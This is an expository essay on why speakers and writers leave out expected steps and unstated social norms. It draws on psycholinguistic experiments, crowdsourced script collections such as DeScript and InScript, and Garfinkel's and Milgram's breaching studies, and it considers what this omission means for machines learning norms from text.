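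However, adults named the instrument just as often when the listener sat beside them and could see the red circle on the screen. She already knew which picture was meant, so naming the instrument didn't help her identify it. The speakers seem to have followed their instruction to distinguish one picture from its twin without checking what the listener still needed to know. Such an instruction can apparently lead speakers to mention expected details even when everyone present already knows them.

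The gap between 93% and 88% was not statistically significant. *Interactive Contexts Increase Informativeness in Children's Referential Communication* (Grigoroglou and Papafragou, 2019) reports a later version of the experiment, with 96 children and 30 adults, in which both groups were more likely to name atypical instruments. This preference may therefore persist, in a weak form, even when the task makes both kinds of instrument equally useful.

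### How strongly surprisal affects speakers

The first experiment also provides a rough check of the surprisal model's numbers. To choose their instruments, Grigoroglou and Papafragou asked a separate group what people use for each action. Adults gave the typical instrument in 73% of answers and the atypical one in less than 6%. If we treat these shares as probabilities, naming the typical instrument carries about 0.45 bits of information and naming the atypical one carries more than 4 bits.

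In the softer version of the model, the log odds of stating something rise by α for each unit of surprisal (in natural logarithms). Mention rates of 87% and 22% have log odds of 1.90 and −1.27, a difference of 3.17. The difference in surprisal is at least ln(0.73/0.06), or 2.50, so α is at most about 1.3 (3.17/2.50). Kravtchenko and Demberg had set α to 7 by hand. At that value, the same difference in surprisal would raise the mention rate from 22% to almost 100%.

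This estimate is crude. Answers to "What do we use to water plants?" don't measure how often people use a watering can, and averaging over different speakers and events may make the response to surprisal look more gradual than it is for any one person. Still, the estimate suggests that real speakers are much less consistent than those in the model's worked examples. They sometimes name the watering can, and about one time in eight they don't mention the hat.

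Mention rates for instruments also shouldn't be applied to the steps of a script. Stating a step takes a clause or a sentence, while naming an instrument usually takes only a few extra words. Sometimes it takes none, since Grigoroglou and Papafragou counted "The man is hammering a fence" as naming the hammer. If the number of extra words matters as the model predicts, speakers should leave out expected steps even more often than expected instruments. None of these experiments tested background conditions or norms.

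### Do speakers do this for the listener?

There are two views of why speakers prefer to mention the unusual. On the *audience design* view, speakers estimate what the listener can infer and leave that out. On the rival view, speakers mention whatever has caught their own attention, such as a man using a hat to water plants. Both views predict that speakers will mention the hat but not a watering can, so the difference between 87% and 22% can't settle which is right.

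Memory could produce the same pattern, at least when people retell a story or describe something that happened last week. In Schank and Abelson's account of script memory, a person who reads about a restaurant meal stores a pointer to the restaurant script, together with tags for whatever departed from it. If people remember their own meals this way, they store the unusual events individually and the ordinary ones only as part of the script. A speaker who reported only the tagged events would leave out the ordinary ones, as would a speaker following Grice's maxims.

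To separate these views, an experimenter has to change what the listener knows while keeping the speaker's knowledge the same. Lockridge and Brennan did this with their pictures, and Grigoroglou and Papafragou did it with their barrier. In the barrier experiment, adults named the instrument 64% of the time when the listener could not see the video and 47% when she could. The listener was a confederate, so the use of confederates can't fully explain why Brown and Dell found no effect. The barrier may have contributed to the effect by making the listener's ignorance so obvious.

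Galati and Brennan (2010) tested the two views against each other by having speakers tell a story more than once. A shorter second telling to the same listener fits both views, because the speaker has rehearsed the story and the listener needs less detail. But speakers shortened the story more for someone who had already heard it than for someone new, although they had rehearsed it in both cases, so rehearsal alone can't explain the difference.

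However, *Speaker-centred syntax in dialogue* reports experiments in which speakers put things they already knew about early in the sentence, whether or not the listener also knew about them. The result was the same when listeners could interact more freely. These experiments concerned word order, though, and speakers might arrange a sentence for their own convenience while still choosing its content for the listener.

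The children in Grigoroglou and Papafragou's first experiment show that speakers can favor unusual details without attending to a particular listener. They named atypical instruments six times as often as typical ones, but named instruments about equally often whether the listener could see the video (23%) or not (20%). This fits Brown and Dell's idea of a generic adjustment. In a third experiment, the researchers turned the task with pairs of drawings into a guessing game and presented the listener as a newcomer who had to find the right picture. This time, children named instruments more often when she could not see which picture was the target. Only 32 children took part, and the researchers called these results preliminary, but they suggest that young children can adjust to a listener when her needs are obvious enough.

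Adults therefore adjust to specific listeners to some extent. But in the first experiment, the listener's view changed adults' overall mention rate by only 17 percentage points, while typicality changed it by 65. Typicality would probably have had a smaller effect if the atypical instruments had been less bizarre than a hat used as a watering can.

Adults often left out typical instruments even when the listener could see nothing. They named these instruments 22% of the time on average across the two conditions. If the two groups were about the same size, the rate for listeners behind the barrier was at most about 44%, and only if speakers in the other group never named a typical instrument. Speakers therefore don't reliably describe the ordinary parts of an event just because the listener didn't see it. The listener behind the barrier had not seen the watering can, but she knew how people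 usually water plants.

### The same preference in online comments

People who write for the public usually don't know what each reader knows, so they must rely mainly on generic adjustments. In *Tell it like it (usually) is(n't)*, Kapron-King, Fletcher and colleagues looked for such adjustments in four months of Reddit comments. They searched for phrases that mention the presence of an instrument ("with a spoon") or its absence ("without a spoon"). Filtering left 499 combinations of a verb, an object and an instrument. They asked 206 people to rate how typical each instrument was on a scale from 1 to 11.

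Writers tended to mention typical instruments when they were absent and atypical ones when they were present. A spoon had a typicality rating of 9.6 for eating chili, and every comment in the sample that mentioned one said it was missing. A spoon was rated only 3.0 for eating spaghetti, and every comment that mentioned one said the person had used it. The overall difference was statistically reliable but small. Instruments mentioned with "without" had an average rating of 7.4, compared with 6.6 for those mentioned with "with", so writers often mentioned the presence of fairly ordinary instruments too. Toothpaste was rated 10.3 for brushing teeth, yet 40% of comments that mentioned it were about brushing with it.

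These comments are evidence that the preference for mentioning the unusual also appears outside the laboratory, when nobody has asked for a description. The figures are not mention rates, because Kapron-King and colleagues counted only comments that mentioned an instrument, which leaves out the many people who ate chili with a spoon and said nothing about the spoon. The comments also don't show whether the writers were thinking of their readers or of what had struck them.

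### Remembering steps that nobody stated

Bower and colleagues found that readers confuse stated actions with implied ones, and *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* cites several other experiments from the same period with similar results. People recalled highly typical actions that the story had not stated, and when they saw those actions in a list, they wrongly identified them as ones they had read.

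The usual explanation is that reading about a familiar activity activates its whole script. Schank and Abelson proposed that the reader then remembers the story as the script plus only the departures from it. Bower and colleagues thought that the memory also includes at least some of the ordinary actions the story mentioned. On both accounts, a reader who later tries to remember whether John paid can find paying in the script, even if the story didn't mention it.

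Researchers therefore have to check the text to find out what an account mentioned, rather than ask people who read it last week.

### When a speaker states the obvious

The remark about John paying the cashier comes from one of 24 stories about everyday activities that Kravtchenko and Demberg used in three experiments, each with 700 people. John's roommate Susan makes the remark to another roommate. Readers rated how often John usually pays when he goes shopping, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other readers answered the same question after reading the story without Susan's remarks. The table gives the average ratings across all stories in which nothing suggested that the character was unusual.

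| How the speaker stated the expected step | Rating without the speaker's remarks | Rating with them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |

Kravtchenko and Demberg use the term *atypicality inference* for the conclusion that John does not usually pay. This inference preserves the assumption that Susan had a reason to speak, because "He paid the cashier" tells the listener something new if John often leaves without paying.

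The surprise that an exclamation mark can suggest does not explain the drop. "He got some apples!" hardly changed how often readers thought John buys apples (40.8 without the remark and 42.5 with it). "Oh yeah, and" does not convey surprise, yet it lowered the ratings almost as much as the exclamation mark did. Both the exclamation mark and "Oh yeah, and" suggest that the speaker meant to pass on this particular fact. With a plain full stop, readers may have taken the sentence as a slip, or as the start of something more interesting, such as "He paid the cashier with euros instead of dollars". Mentioning a step also tended to lower its rating more when readers had thought it more habitual to begin with.

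Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, found that readers were split in how they interpreted the obvious sentence. The average rating of 72 still means that John usually pays, but it doesn't mean that every reader became slightly less sure of him. They repeated the exclamation-mark experiment with 193 people and got almost the same average ratings as the original, 85.7 without the obvious sentence and 72.6 with it. They also asked people to explain each rating, and two annotators sorted the explanations without seeing the ratings.

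| Explanation for the rating | Number | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The step is unusual for this person | 528 | 51.8 |
| The step is normal in this activity | 457 | 93.8 |
| The reader considered that it might be unusual, then rejected the idea | 71 | 95.5 |

In one story, David says of his friend Mary, who has been to a Chinese restaurant, "She ate there!" One reader suggested that Mary doesn't always eat at restaurants because she sometimes interviews people in them. Another thought she probably did eat, because she must have been too tired after a long day to go just for a drink.

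Individuals were fairly consistent. Each person saw six stories with an obvious sentence, over two sessions at least two weeks apart. Of the 193 people, 80 drew the inference in at least four of the six stories, and 51 declined to draw it in at least four. The first group's average rating was 50.5 with the obvious sentence and 84.6 without it, while the second group's ratings hardly differed. People who did better on tests of reasoning were somewhat more likely to draw the inference. People gave their explanations after their ratings, so some may have thought of the reason only when asked.

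The newest evidence comes from a dissertation by Ryzhova (2026), *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans*. It includes the 2023 experiment and adds three in which people had a second task. In one, they listened to the stories while doing a tracking task. In the others, they had to remember words while rating how typical the step was. The extra task made people less accurate on questions about the stories, but it did not reliably weaken the inference. Ryzhova had expected it to, because the leading theories imply that an inference so dependent on context should take mental effort. She suggested that script knowledge may be so readily available that people notice an obvious statement without trying. In a further experiment, people's responses were stable between sessions.

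These replications make the basic effect hard to dismiss, but they come from the same research group at Saarland University and use the same kind of story. In all of them, the reader overhears one character talking to another. A real listener could ask "Why, doesn't he usually?", and she would know something about the speaker's habits. That knowledge probably matters. Reksnes, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced people to two speakers, one more informative than the other, and then asked them to complete sentences by each. People wrote more informative completions for the more informative speaker. Similarly, a listener who knows that her uncle always describes his shopping trips in detail may infer nothing about his honesty when he says that he paid.

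### A further reason for silence

In the surprisal model, the risk of misleading a listener in this way would be another reason to leave out an obvious step. The risk would be greatest for the most expected steps, which already convey too little information to be worth stating.

The habit of leaving out ordinary steps may also sustain itself. Speakers usually don't mention paying, so a listener who hears about it looks for a special reason. A speaker with no special reason therefore does better to leave it out. This can continue even when speakers have no need to save time or words. An account that included every ordinary step would make the event seem stranger to some readers than an account with gaps would.

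It is less clear how often speakers stay silent for this reason. Kravtchenko and Demberg measured what readers concluded, not what speakers chose to say, and a plain statement lowered the ratings by only about five points. They used only steps that a person could skip, such as paying before leaving a store. Another experiment could compare these with equally expected steps that nobody can skip, such as using a racket to play tennis. If speakers keep quiet to avoid casting doubt on someone, they should be more willing to mention the steps that nobody can skip. If they simply don't bother to say what everyone knows, they should leave out both kinds equally often.

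## How complete are written descriptions of everyday activities?

A researcher who wants to know the steps of an activity can ask people to list them. The purpose of the exchange is then to describe the steps, so under Grice's maxim of quantity people have a reason to state ones they would leave out of an anecdote. In the 2000s and 2010s, several research groups collected thousands of these lists over the internet. The lists include many steps that ordinary stories leave out, but each person omits steps that others include, and some steps are missing from every list.

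### Why researchers stopped relying on existing text

*Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts* (2019) quotes a blog post about a meal out. The blogger finds one restaurant full, chooses another and describes four dishes and the drinks. The post does not mention sitting down, ordering, a waiter, a menu or a bill. A program that learned only from this post would learn more about the food than about what usually happens at a restaurant.

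Modi, Titov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Modeling Semantic Expectation* that stories also tend to mix several activities and touch on each only briefly. People seldom write about the dullest activities at all. For *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts*, annotators labelled 504 blog stories, chosen because they seemed likely to cover at least one of 200 everyday scenarios. Eating in a restaurant took up 387 sentences in 21 stories, compared with 34 sentences in three stories for taking a bath, and 19 of the scenarios never appeared.

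Using only texts about the relevant activity reintroduces the bias toward events people find worth telling. *Learning to predict script events from domain specific text* describes an attempt to learn the restaurant script from stories on the website "Dinners from Hell". The researchers considered their results promising, but these stories presumably include events such as sending a dish back to the kitchen more often than ordinary restaurant visits do.

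Regneri, Koller and Pinkal (2010), in *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments*, decided against using such texts because writers rarely spell out scripts that everyone knows, such as shopping. They acknowledged that other researchers had extracted outlines of procedures, such as a criminal case, from text. They also thought that text might work best for specialist or culture-specific knowledge, which the public may not have. Both points fit the maxim of quantity, since writers do explain procedures that their readers don't know.

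### Asking the public

Open Mind Common Sense, a project led by Push Singh at the MIT Media Lab, invited visitors to its website to type in things that everyone takes for granted. By January 2004, about 14,000 people had contributed 700,000 statements, some of which were not obvious. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) cites an early evaluation in which judges classed about 47% of the statements as general, such as "Dew is wet", and 16% as specific facts, such as Eritrea being part of Africa.

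*Volunteers Created the Web* argued for going back to existing text and treating everyone who had written a web page as a volunteer who had unintentionally contributed common sense. This would provide far more text than asking the public for contributions, but more text doesn't help with a step that writers have no reason to mention.

A related project, Open Mind Indoor Common Sense (OMICS), collected knowledge for robots in homes and offices. *Common Sense Data Acquisition for Indoor Mobile Robots* (Gupta and Kochenderfer, 2004) describes its website, where visitors filled in the blanks in sentences. One type of prompt named a task, such as watering indoor plants, and asked for seven short steps. By March 2004, the site had received about 29,000 submissions, but only 120 were for tasks, compared with 5,804 for naming objects. Gupta and Kochenderfer suspected that prompts requiring more thought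 and typing discouraged people. OMICS later grew to 9,044 lists for 175 scenarios, although some scenarios were as small as opening a door.

OMICS also included prompts about causes, such as "A computer is off when a ___ is ___." An answer might name a background condition that a list of steps would not normally include, such as whether the power is on. But reviewers rejected a larger share of answers to these prompts than to any other type, and Gupta and Kochenderfer reported that some people found it hard to decide how one object affects another.

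Regneri and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to ask 25 people to describe each of 22 scenarios as a typical sequence of events in "bullet point style". This kind of short, ordered list is called an *event sequence description*. Each list had to have between 5 and 16 steps. People could skip scenarios they didn't know, and the researchers received 493 lists with an average of nine steps.

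Even these lists have gaps. One person described eating in a fast-food restaurant in 16 steps, including listening to the cashier repeat the order and putting away the credit card, but left out eating. The list ends when the customer gets a drink. Eating may have seemed too obvious to state, but the writer had also reached the limit of 16 steps. Another person used only seven steps, from looking at the menu to eating the food, and left out entering and leaving the restaurant.

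DeScript, a collection by Wanzare and colleagues, followed in 2016. It contains about 100 lists for each of 40 scenarios, written by 320 native English speakers with the same limits of 5 to 16 steps per list. The writers earned 20 cents per list and took less than three minutes on average. Because they were paid by the list, they had a reason to be brief regardless of what a reader would already know.

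### Three ways to bake a cake

Wanzare and colleagues print three people's lists for baking a cake, with 7, 10 and 16 steps. The table compares shortened versions of the lists, with a dash where a list lacks a step.

| Part of the activity | 7-step list | 10-step list | 16-step list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the cake mix | Get it | Buy it | Take it from the shelf |
| Get other ingredients and tools | – | – | Ingredients, bowl, spoon or fork |
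| Make the batter | Mix in the extras | Add ingredients, mix well | Add ingredients, stir, break up clumps |
| Prepare the pan | Prepare it | Grease it | Spray or grease it |
| Preheat the oven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fill the pan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put it in the oven | Yes | – | Yes |
| Set a timer | – | – | Yes |
| Bake | – | Yes | Yes |
| Take it out of the oven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test it with a toothpick | – | – | Yes |
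| Let it cool | – | Yes | Yes |
| Remove it from the pan | – | Yes | Yes |
| Ice it | – | Yes | – |

The 7-step list includes putting the cake in the oven and taking it out, but not baking it. The 10-step list includes baking the cake but not putting it in the oven. Any reader can fill these gaps, because one step implies the other. The missing icing in the other two lists is harder to interpret, because the writers may have left the step out or may have been thinking of a plain cake.

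The 16-step list is the most detailed, but it omits buying the mix and icing the cake. Its writer used all 16 available steps, several of them on fetching things from the kitchen. When the number of steps is fixed, describing the beginning in more detail leaves fewer steps for the end.

None of the three lists mentions turning off the oven, but another DeScript list for baking a cake, printed in Sancheti and Rudinger's *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?* (2021), includes "turn off oven". Each person leaves out something different, so *pooling*, or combining many people's lists into one script, gives a more complete description than any single list.

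### Matching one person's steps with another's

Combining lists requires deciding which steps are the same. For ten scenarios, Wanzare and colleagues showed online workers two lists at a time, with certain steps highlighted in one. Workers could link each highlighted step to a step in the other list, choose the place between two steps where it would usually happen, or say that it had no place in that list. The table gives the results for five of the scenarios and the total for all ten.

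| Scenario | Matched a step in the other list | Had a place there but was not stated | Had no place there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding on a bus | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Taking a bath | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Baking a cake | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Flying in an airplane | 54% | 39% | 6% |
| Repairing a flat bicycle tire | 48% | 33% | 20% |
| All ten scenarios (31,125 links) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The middle column comes closest to measuring omission. In these cases, the worker knew where the step belonged even though the other writer had not stated it. But some of these steps were optional, so the other writer may not have had them in mind. Workers also chose this option for steps that experts considered present. For example, workers placed "take the book home" as a separate step after "leave library", while experts treated the two as the same step.

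Most of the last column probably has little to do with omission. Workers tended to find no place for entries that were not really events, such as "carefully follow instructions step by step", or that were barely related to the activity, such as singing on the bus.

These percentages do not describe typical steps. Wanzare and colleagues wanted examples that would help a program group descriptions of the same step, so they deliberately chose many that such a program had trouble grouping. These made up about 600 of the roughly 1,020 descriptions they presented for each scenario. The 31% is probably too high for steps in general, because an unusual step is likely to be both hard to group and missing from the other list.

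The method also has a bias in the opposite direction. A worker can look for a step in the second list only if the first writer stated it, so the steps that people mention most often are tested most often. Suppose that an activity has ten steps, and that five of them appear in 90% of lists and the other five in 10%. (These figures are invented.) The average list then contains five of the ten steps. But a step picked at random from one list has a 90% chance of being one of the common ones, so the chance of finding it in another list is

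0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The lists match 82% of the time, although each contains only half of the steps. If the activity had five more steps that nobody listed, each list would contain only a third of the steps, and the lists would still match 82% of the time. Agreement between lists therefore doesn't measure how many steps they all leave out.

### Stories told as if to a child

The same group at Saarland University also collected stories. For *InScript*, Modi, Anikina and colleagues (2016) asked people to describe an occasion when they had carried out one of ten DeScript scenarios, such as taking a bath or riding a bus. They kept 910 stories, which averaged 217 words.

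Modi and colleagues tried several versions of the instructions and settled on one that asked people to tell the story "as if explaining it to a child", in at least 150 words. A child shares less common ground with the writer than an adult does, which gives the writer a reason to say more. Parents similarly mention typical features more often to younger children. The resulting stories were simple and explicit. In one, the bather plugs the tub and fills it with water at about 98 degrees. Modi and colleagues gave no figures for the other versions, so it is unclear how much detail the imagined child added. *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts* criticizes stories of this kind as unnatural because they are so explicit. That explicitness also means that a step missing from these stories is unlikely to be common in ordinary ones.

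The researchers drew up a *template* for each scenario, listing the types of event that belong to it. Students then labelled every verb in the stories with one of these types or with a general label, such as "unrelated". The templates contained 19.2 event types on average, from 14 for planting a tree to 29 for flying. The average story mentioned 10.1 event types.

The share of template steps missing from the stories, nearly half, overstates how much writers left out, because a template includes steps that happen only on some occasions. For example, the template for taking a bath includes adding bubble bath or scent, but a writer who used neither had no such step to report. Suppose that a template has 20 steps, ten of which always happen and ten of which each happen half the time. The average occasion then has 15 steps, so a story that mentions ten of them has a mention rate of 67%, rather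 than the 50% calculated from the full template.

The template may also lack steps that do happen. If that same activity had ten more steps that always happened but never appeared in the template, an average occasion would have 25 steps and the mention rate would fall to 40%. So 10.1 out of 19.2 could overestimate or underestimate completeness. Finding out which would require a record of the bath itself.

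More than a third of the 86 stories about flying mentioned fastening a seat belt, but none mentioned unfastening it. Everyone who fastens a belt has to unfasten it before leaving the plane, so no recording is needed to show that the two events are equally common. With no mentions in 86 stories, the true mention rate for unfastening is probably below about 3.5% for stories of this kind.

Both steps take the same effort to write down, so effort can't explain the difference. Surprisal may explain part of it. A reader who learns that the passenger got off the plane can be certain that she undid her belt, but slightly less certain that she fastened it. Writers may also remember fastening the belt better, because cabin crew tell passengers to do it and check that they have. The stories can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that people asked to imagine a child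 still omit some steps, including one that a child would have to be shown.

### The limits of pooling

Pooling lists works well for steps that some people mention. If 10% of people include a step, and they write independently of each other, the chance that it appears in at least one of 50 lists is more than 99%. Pooling works much less well for steps that hardly anyone mentions, and it can't recover a step that everyone omits.

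Modi and colleagues drafted each template after reading some of the stories. They then added events from the other stories and labels for any steps in DeScript that the template lacked. The final template for flying still has no label for unfastening a seat belt, so the DeScript lists apparently did not include that step either. Using two collections made the templates more complete, but both contain only what people chose to write. Comparing a story with a template therefore shows only what one writer left out that others included.

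Rules for cleaning the data can remove even more steps. Regneri and colleagues used a program that lines up the lists so that descriptions of the same event share a row, with gaps where a list omits the event. They then discarded events with only one description. In their paper's example of four lists for the fast-food restaurant, 13 of the 23 rows contain only one description, including the rows for standing in line, clearing the tray and leaving. A script built from those four lists alone would omit all three steps. The script built from the full collection includes standing in line because other people had written "get in line" or "wait in line".

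Wanzare and colleagues had experts group the steps in 50 lists for each of ten scenarios, and removed steps that appeared only once. Modi and colleagues required a new type of event to appear in at least five stories. The table shows how these rules affect rare steps, again assuming that people write independently. It uses 91 stories, the average per InScript scenario.

| Share of writers who mention the step | Chance that at least 1 of 50 lists includes it | Chance that at least 2 of 50 lists include it | Chance that at least 5 of 91 stories include it |
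|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 5% | 92% | 72% | 48% |
| 2% | 64% | 26% | 4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing rare entries gets rid of mistakes and personal habits. In the DeScript lists, for example, one person's description of riding on a bus included praying that it would be on time. But a step can be rare in the lists either because few people do it or because nearly everyone does it and few think it worth stating. Airing the bathroom after a bath, for instance, appeared only once in the InScript stories, so Modi and colleagues moved it to a general category for infrequent events.

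In DeScript, the experts excluded about 10.5% of the steps they examined overall, and 19% of those for grocery shopping. These figures include both steps that appeared only once and steps the experts judged to be outside the script, so they don't show how many obvious steps the rule removed.

Judgements about what belongs in a script can also exclude ordinary steps, however often people mention them. The experts decided that storing leftover cake in the fridge was related to baking a cake but not part of it. In one InScript story, the writer goes into the bathroom and shuts the door before taking a bath, which Modi and colleagues give as an example of an event related to the script but not part of it. In a shared house, though, other people may expect the bather to shut the door, and a template without that step omits this norm.

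### Should a script include every step?

Modi and colleagues wrote that scripts describe "cognitively prominent events" and are not supposed to list every logically necessary step, so they did not consider it a defect that the template left out unfastening the seat belt. On this view, a template that included that step would be a worse description of what people have in mind when they think about flying.

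Some evidence suggests that people describe activities at a shared level of detail. When Bower and colleagues asked students to describe familiar activities, the students largely agreed on the actions, their order, and how to divide them into scenes. A shared level of detail also suits the purpose of the InScript collection, which was to study how script knowledge affects people's understanding of text. A reader who expects the waiter to bring the food does not need to think about every movement of the waiter's arm.

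But researchers define scripts in different ways. Regneri and colleagues described the restaurant script as events, such as ordering and leaving, that "must occur in a certain order" for the activity to count as eating in a restaurant. By that definition, a list that omits leaving is incomplete, even if leaving is too dull to be prominent. Only one of the three fast-food lists they printed includes leaving.

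The choice of definition matters when someone uses the lists for another purpose. Sancheti and Rudinger trained language models on DeScript to produce complete sequences of events for new scenarios. A list that is good enough for a human reader may not be enough for a machine that has to carry out the activity, so people who write programs for a simulated robot have to include movements they would never mention to another person.

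Like importance, prominence can explain what people mention only if researchers measure it separately from what people mention. They could ask passengers to rate how central various events are to taking a flight, including fastening and unfastening the seat belt. If passengers rated these two about equally, the step missing from descriptions would look more like something people left out than something they consider less central to flying.

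## Why norms that everyone follows seldom appear in stories

A reader can infer that an airline passenger unfastened her seat belt from the fact that she got off the plane. It is harder to infer that someone followed a norm, because the rest of an account seldom depends on it. A customer who waits in line at a pharmacy and one who pushes to the front both go home with their medicine, and they could describe the visit in the same words.

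There are also reasons to expect that people won't mention the norm itself:

1. Like paying for a meal, complying is too predictable to be worth reporting.
2. Reporting it can mislead. "I waited my turn" could raise the same kind of doubt as "He paid the cashier!"
3. People who follow a well-established norm seldom consider breaking it. A customer who never thought of climbing over the counter has no decision against it to report.
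4. Listeners don't wonder about it either, so the speaker has no question to answer.

If this is right, people giving ordinary accounts will mention neither that they followed the norm nor that they could have broken it. The least certain claim is that people don't consider breaking it. That is plausible for climbing over the counter, but many people in a slow line have probably thought about going to the front.

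### Three meanings of silence

An act that no account mentions may be universal, forbidden or irrelevant. Customers in a pharmacy normally stand back while the person ahead talks to the pharmacist. They don't take medicine from behind the counter. They shift from one foot to the other while they wait. An account of collecting a prescription is unlikely to mention any of this. But a robot sent to collect one would have to stand back and not take anything from behind the counter, whereas it wouldn't matter whether it shifted its weight.

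Here is an invented account of such a visit:

> Went to get my prescription after work. The line was nearly out of the door, and then they only had half the tablets, so I have to go back on Thursday.

Suppose that 100 customers write accounts like this one. (The figures are also invented.)

| What the customer did | Customers who did it | Accounts in which the customer mentions it |
|---|---|---|
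| Collected some medicine | 95 | 90 |
| Waited in line | 80 | 12 |
| Pushed in front of someone | 2 | 0 |
| Stood back from the person at the counter | 80 | 0 |
| Shifted from one foot to the other | 80 | 0 |
| Took medicine from behind the counter | 0 | 0 |

A system learning from these accounts has only the last column. It could conclude from the 12 mentions of the line that pharmacies have lines and that customers sometimes wait in them. If two customers also complained about people who pushed in, the system could conclude from those two sentences alone that some customers object to pushing in.

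The 12 mentions of waiting don't show whether the other 88 customers also waited, since those customers may have found no line or walked past it. The mentions also don't show whether customers owe it to each other to wait or have no faster way to reach the counter. The last three rows look identical, although they contain a courtesy, a fidget and a theft.

The learner can infer almost nothing from the lack of any mention of standing back. If each of the 80 customers who stood back had a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning it, the chance that none of them would is 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%. If nobody had stood back, the chance would be 100%, which is too close to 92% for the learner to tell the two cases apart.

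Silence about theft can be more informative. If ten customers had stolen their medicine and each had an even chance of mentioning it, the chance that all ten would leave it out would be only about 0.1%. But the learner would need an estimate in advance of how readily people report thefts, and thieves have a reason to keep quiet. Even correct evidence that theft is rare would not show that it is wrong. Paying for a prescription entirely in small coins is also rare, but it is allowed.

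### Garfinkel's exercises

To make unstated understandings explicit, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation on one side of a page and what the speakers had understood by it on the other (*Studies in Ethnomethodology*, 1967). One student's conversation with his wife began with the news that their son had put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. To explain this, the student had to add that the boy had previously been too short to reach the meter.

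Garfinkel kept asking for more accuracy and detail. Eventually he told the students to assume he knew only what they had literally written, and they gave up, complaining that the task was impossible. Every explanation relied on further understandings that they would then have to explain.

Garfinkel's classroom exercise had no counts or comparison group, and no real listener has as little in common with a speaker as he pretended to have. The exercise gives good reason to doubt that anyone can write a complete account of even a short conversation, but it does not show that the useful rules for visiting a pharmacy are too numerous to list.

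Garfinkel also had students break everyday expectations, in what sociologists now call *breaching experiments*. In one exercise, students behaved at home as if they were lodgers. Their distant politeness left relatives bewildered, embarrassed or angry, and some accused the students of being selfish or impolite. Few families would think to state the rule that children shouldn't treat their parents as landlords. Many relatives were not amused even after the students explained themselves. One student's sister replied, "We're not rats, you know" (quoted from Garfinkel's book in Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*).

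In another exercise, students had to bargain over goods that a store sold at a standard price. They were anxious beforehand, but this eased once they started, and they were surprised that they could succeed. The rule they had been afraid to break was less firm than they thought, but people who never test a rule can't find this out.

### Asking for a seat on the subway

In 1972, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had ten students ask New York subway riders for their seats. Luo (2004) writes in *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?* that Milgram wanted to study the unwritten rules of the subway, including the rule that a seat belongs to whoever gets there first. The students worked in pairs, with one asking and the other observing.

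When students asked 41 riders for a seat without giving a reason, 68% stood up or moved over. The share fell to about 40% when the student said it was hard to read a book standing up, and also when riders had just overheard the student asking someone else whether such a request would be all right. About half agreed when they received the request in a written note.

Milgram and his colleagues thought that riders who were asked for their seat without a reason had assumed one, such as illness. A feeble reason about a book would have prevented this, and the overheard conversation would have given riders time to prepare a refusal. Illness was a reasonable guess, since one student felt sick and wondered whether this had helped her. When Maury Silver tried the experiment later, he turned so pale that the rider jumped up and put him in the seat.

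The experimenters found these requests much harder than the riders did. The first student to try had promised 20 attempts but stopped after 14. Milgram could not get the words out at first, and once he had a seat, he felt he had to act in a way that would justify his request. Two reporters who repeated the experiment in 2004 also struggled, although 13 of the 15 people they asked gave up their seats.

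Breaching exercises can show that people hold an expectation they have never needed to state, and how strongly it restrains them. Most of Milgram's riders did not enforce the rule about seats, yet his students could hardly bring themselves to break it. With only 41 riders, the true share who would not enforce the rule could be anywhere from about 53% to 80%, and the result applies to one city in one year.

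People's reactions to a violation are also a poor measure of whether a norm exists. *Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines* (Milgram et al., 1986) describes an experiment in which people cut into 129 lines in New York, at places such as railroad ticket counters. Someone objected 54% of the time when a single intruder cut in. When two of the experimenters' colleagues were also standing in the line and did nothing, the figure fell to 5%, although the rule against cutting in was presumably the same.

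Many breaches go unchallenged. When Berger and Hevenstone observed reactions to littering, people intervened directly in 10% of cases in Bern and 4% in New York, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. Livingston (2017), a sociologist writing about similar student assignments, noted that some people ignore the breach, others guess that it is a stunt, and some students invent their results because they lack the courage to break the norm. So a learner should not treat a lack of objections as permission, whether it is watching a line of people or reading about one.

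A strong reaction does not prove that a norm exists, either. Relatives of the supposed lodgers may have been reacting to behaviour that was strange rather than wrong. A breaching exercise can also only test a rule that someone has already thought of. Milgram got his idea from his mother-in-law, who complained that nobody had offered her a seat on the subway.

### The case for learning norms from stories

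That complaint is a small piece of evidence for the opposite view, that people talk about norms a good deal. They complain when someone cuts in line, apologize when they do it by accident ("Sorry, were you in line?") and tell the offender where the line starts. They write to advice columns and read moral tales to their children. If a rare breach is worth reporting, reporting bias helps a learner. The learner can also find out from a single account, such as a complaint, that an act is wrong, but not how common it is.

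In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) proposed that an artificial intelligence that understands stories could learn the tacit values of the culture that produced them. They wrote that stories encode shared knowledge, social protocols and "examples of proper and improper behaviour" (quoted in Flood, 2016, *Robots could learn human values by reading stories, research suggests*).

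Riedl (2016) argues in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that programmers cannot write down every value, but each culture has many stories whose characters show how to behave, from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. A story can also include a character's thoughts, which an observer of the same events could not see. Some stories make the moral obvious, such as the one about George Washington admitting that he chopped down a cherry tree.

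In *Knowledge and Memory*, Schank and Abelson made the bold claim that virtually all human knowledge is based on stories about past experiences. If so, people must have learned their norms from stories, and a machine might too. But people also stand in lines and have parents who pull them back when they push in, so the stories that are enough for a person may not be enough for a system that has only text.

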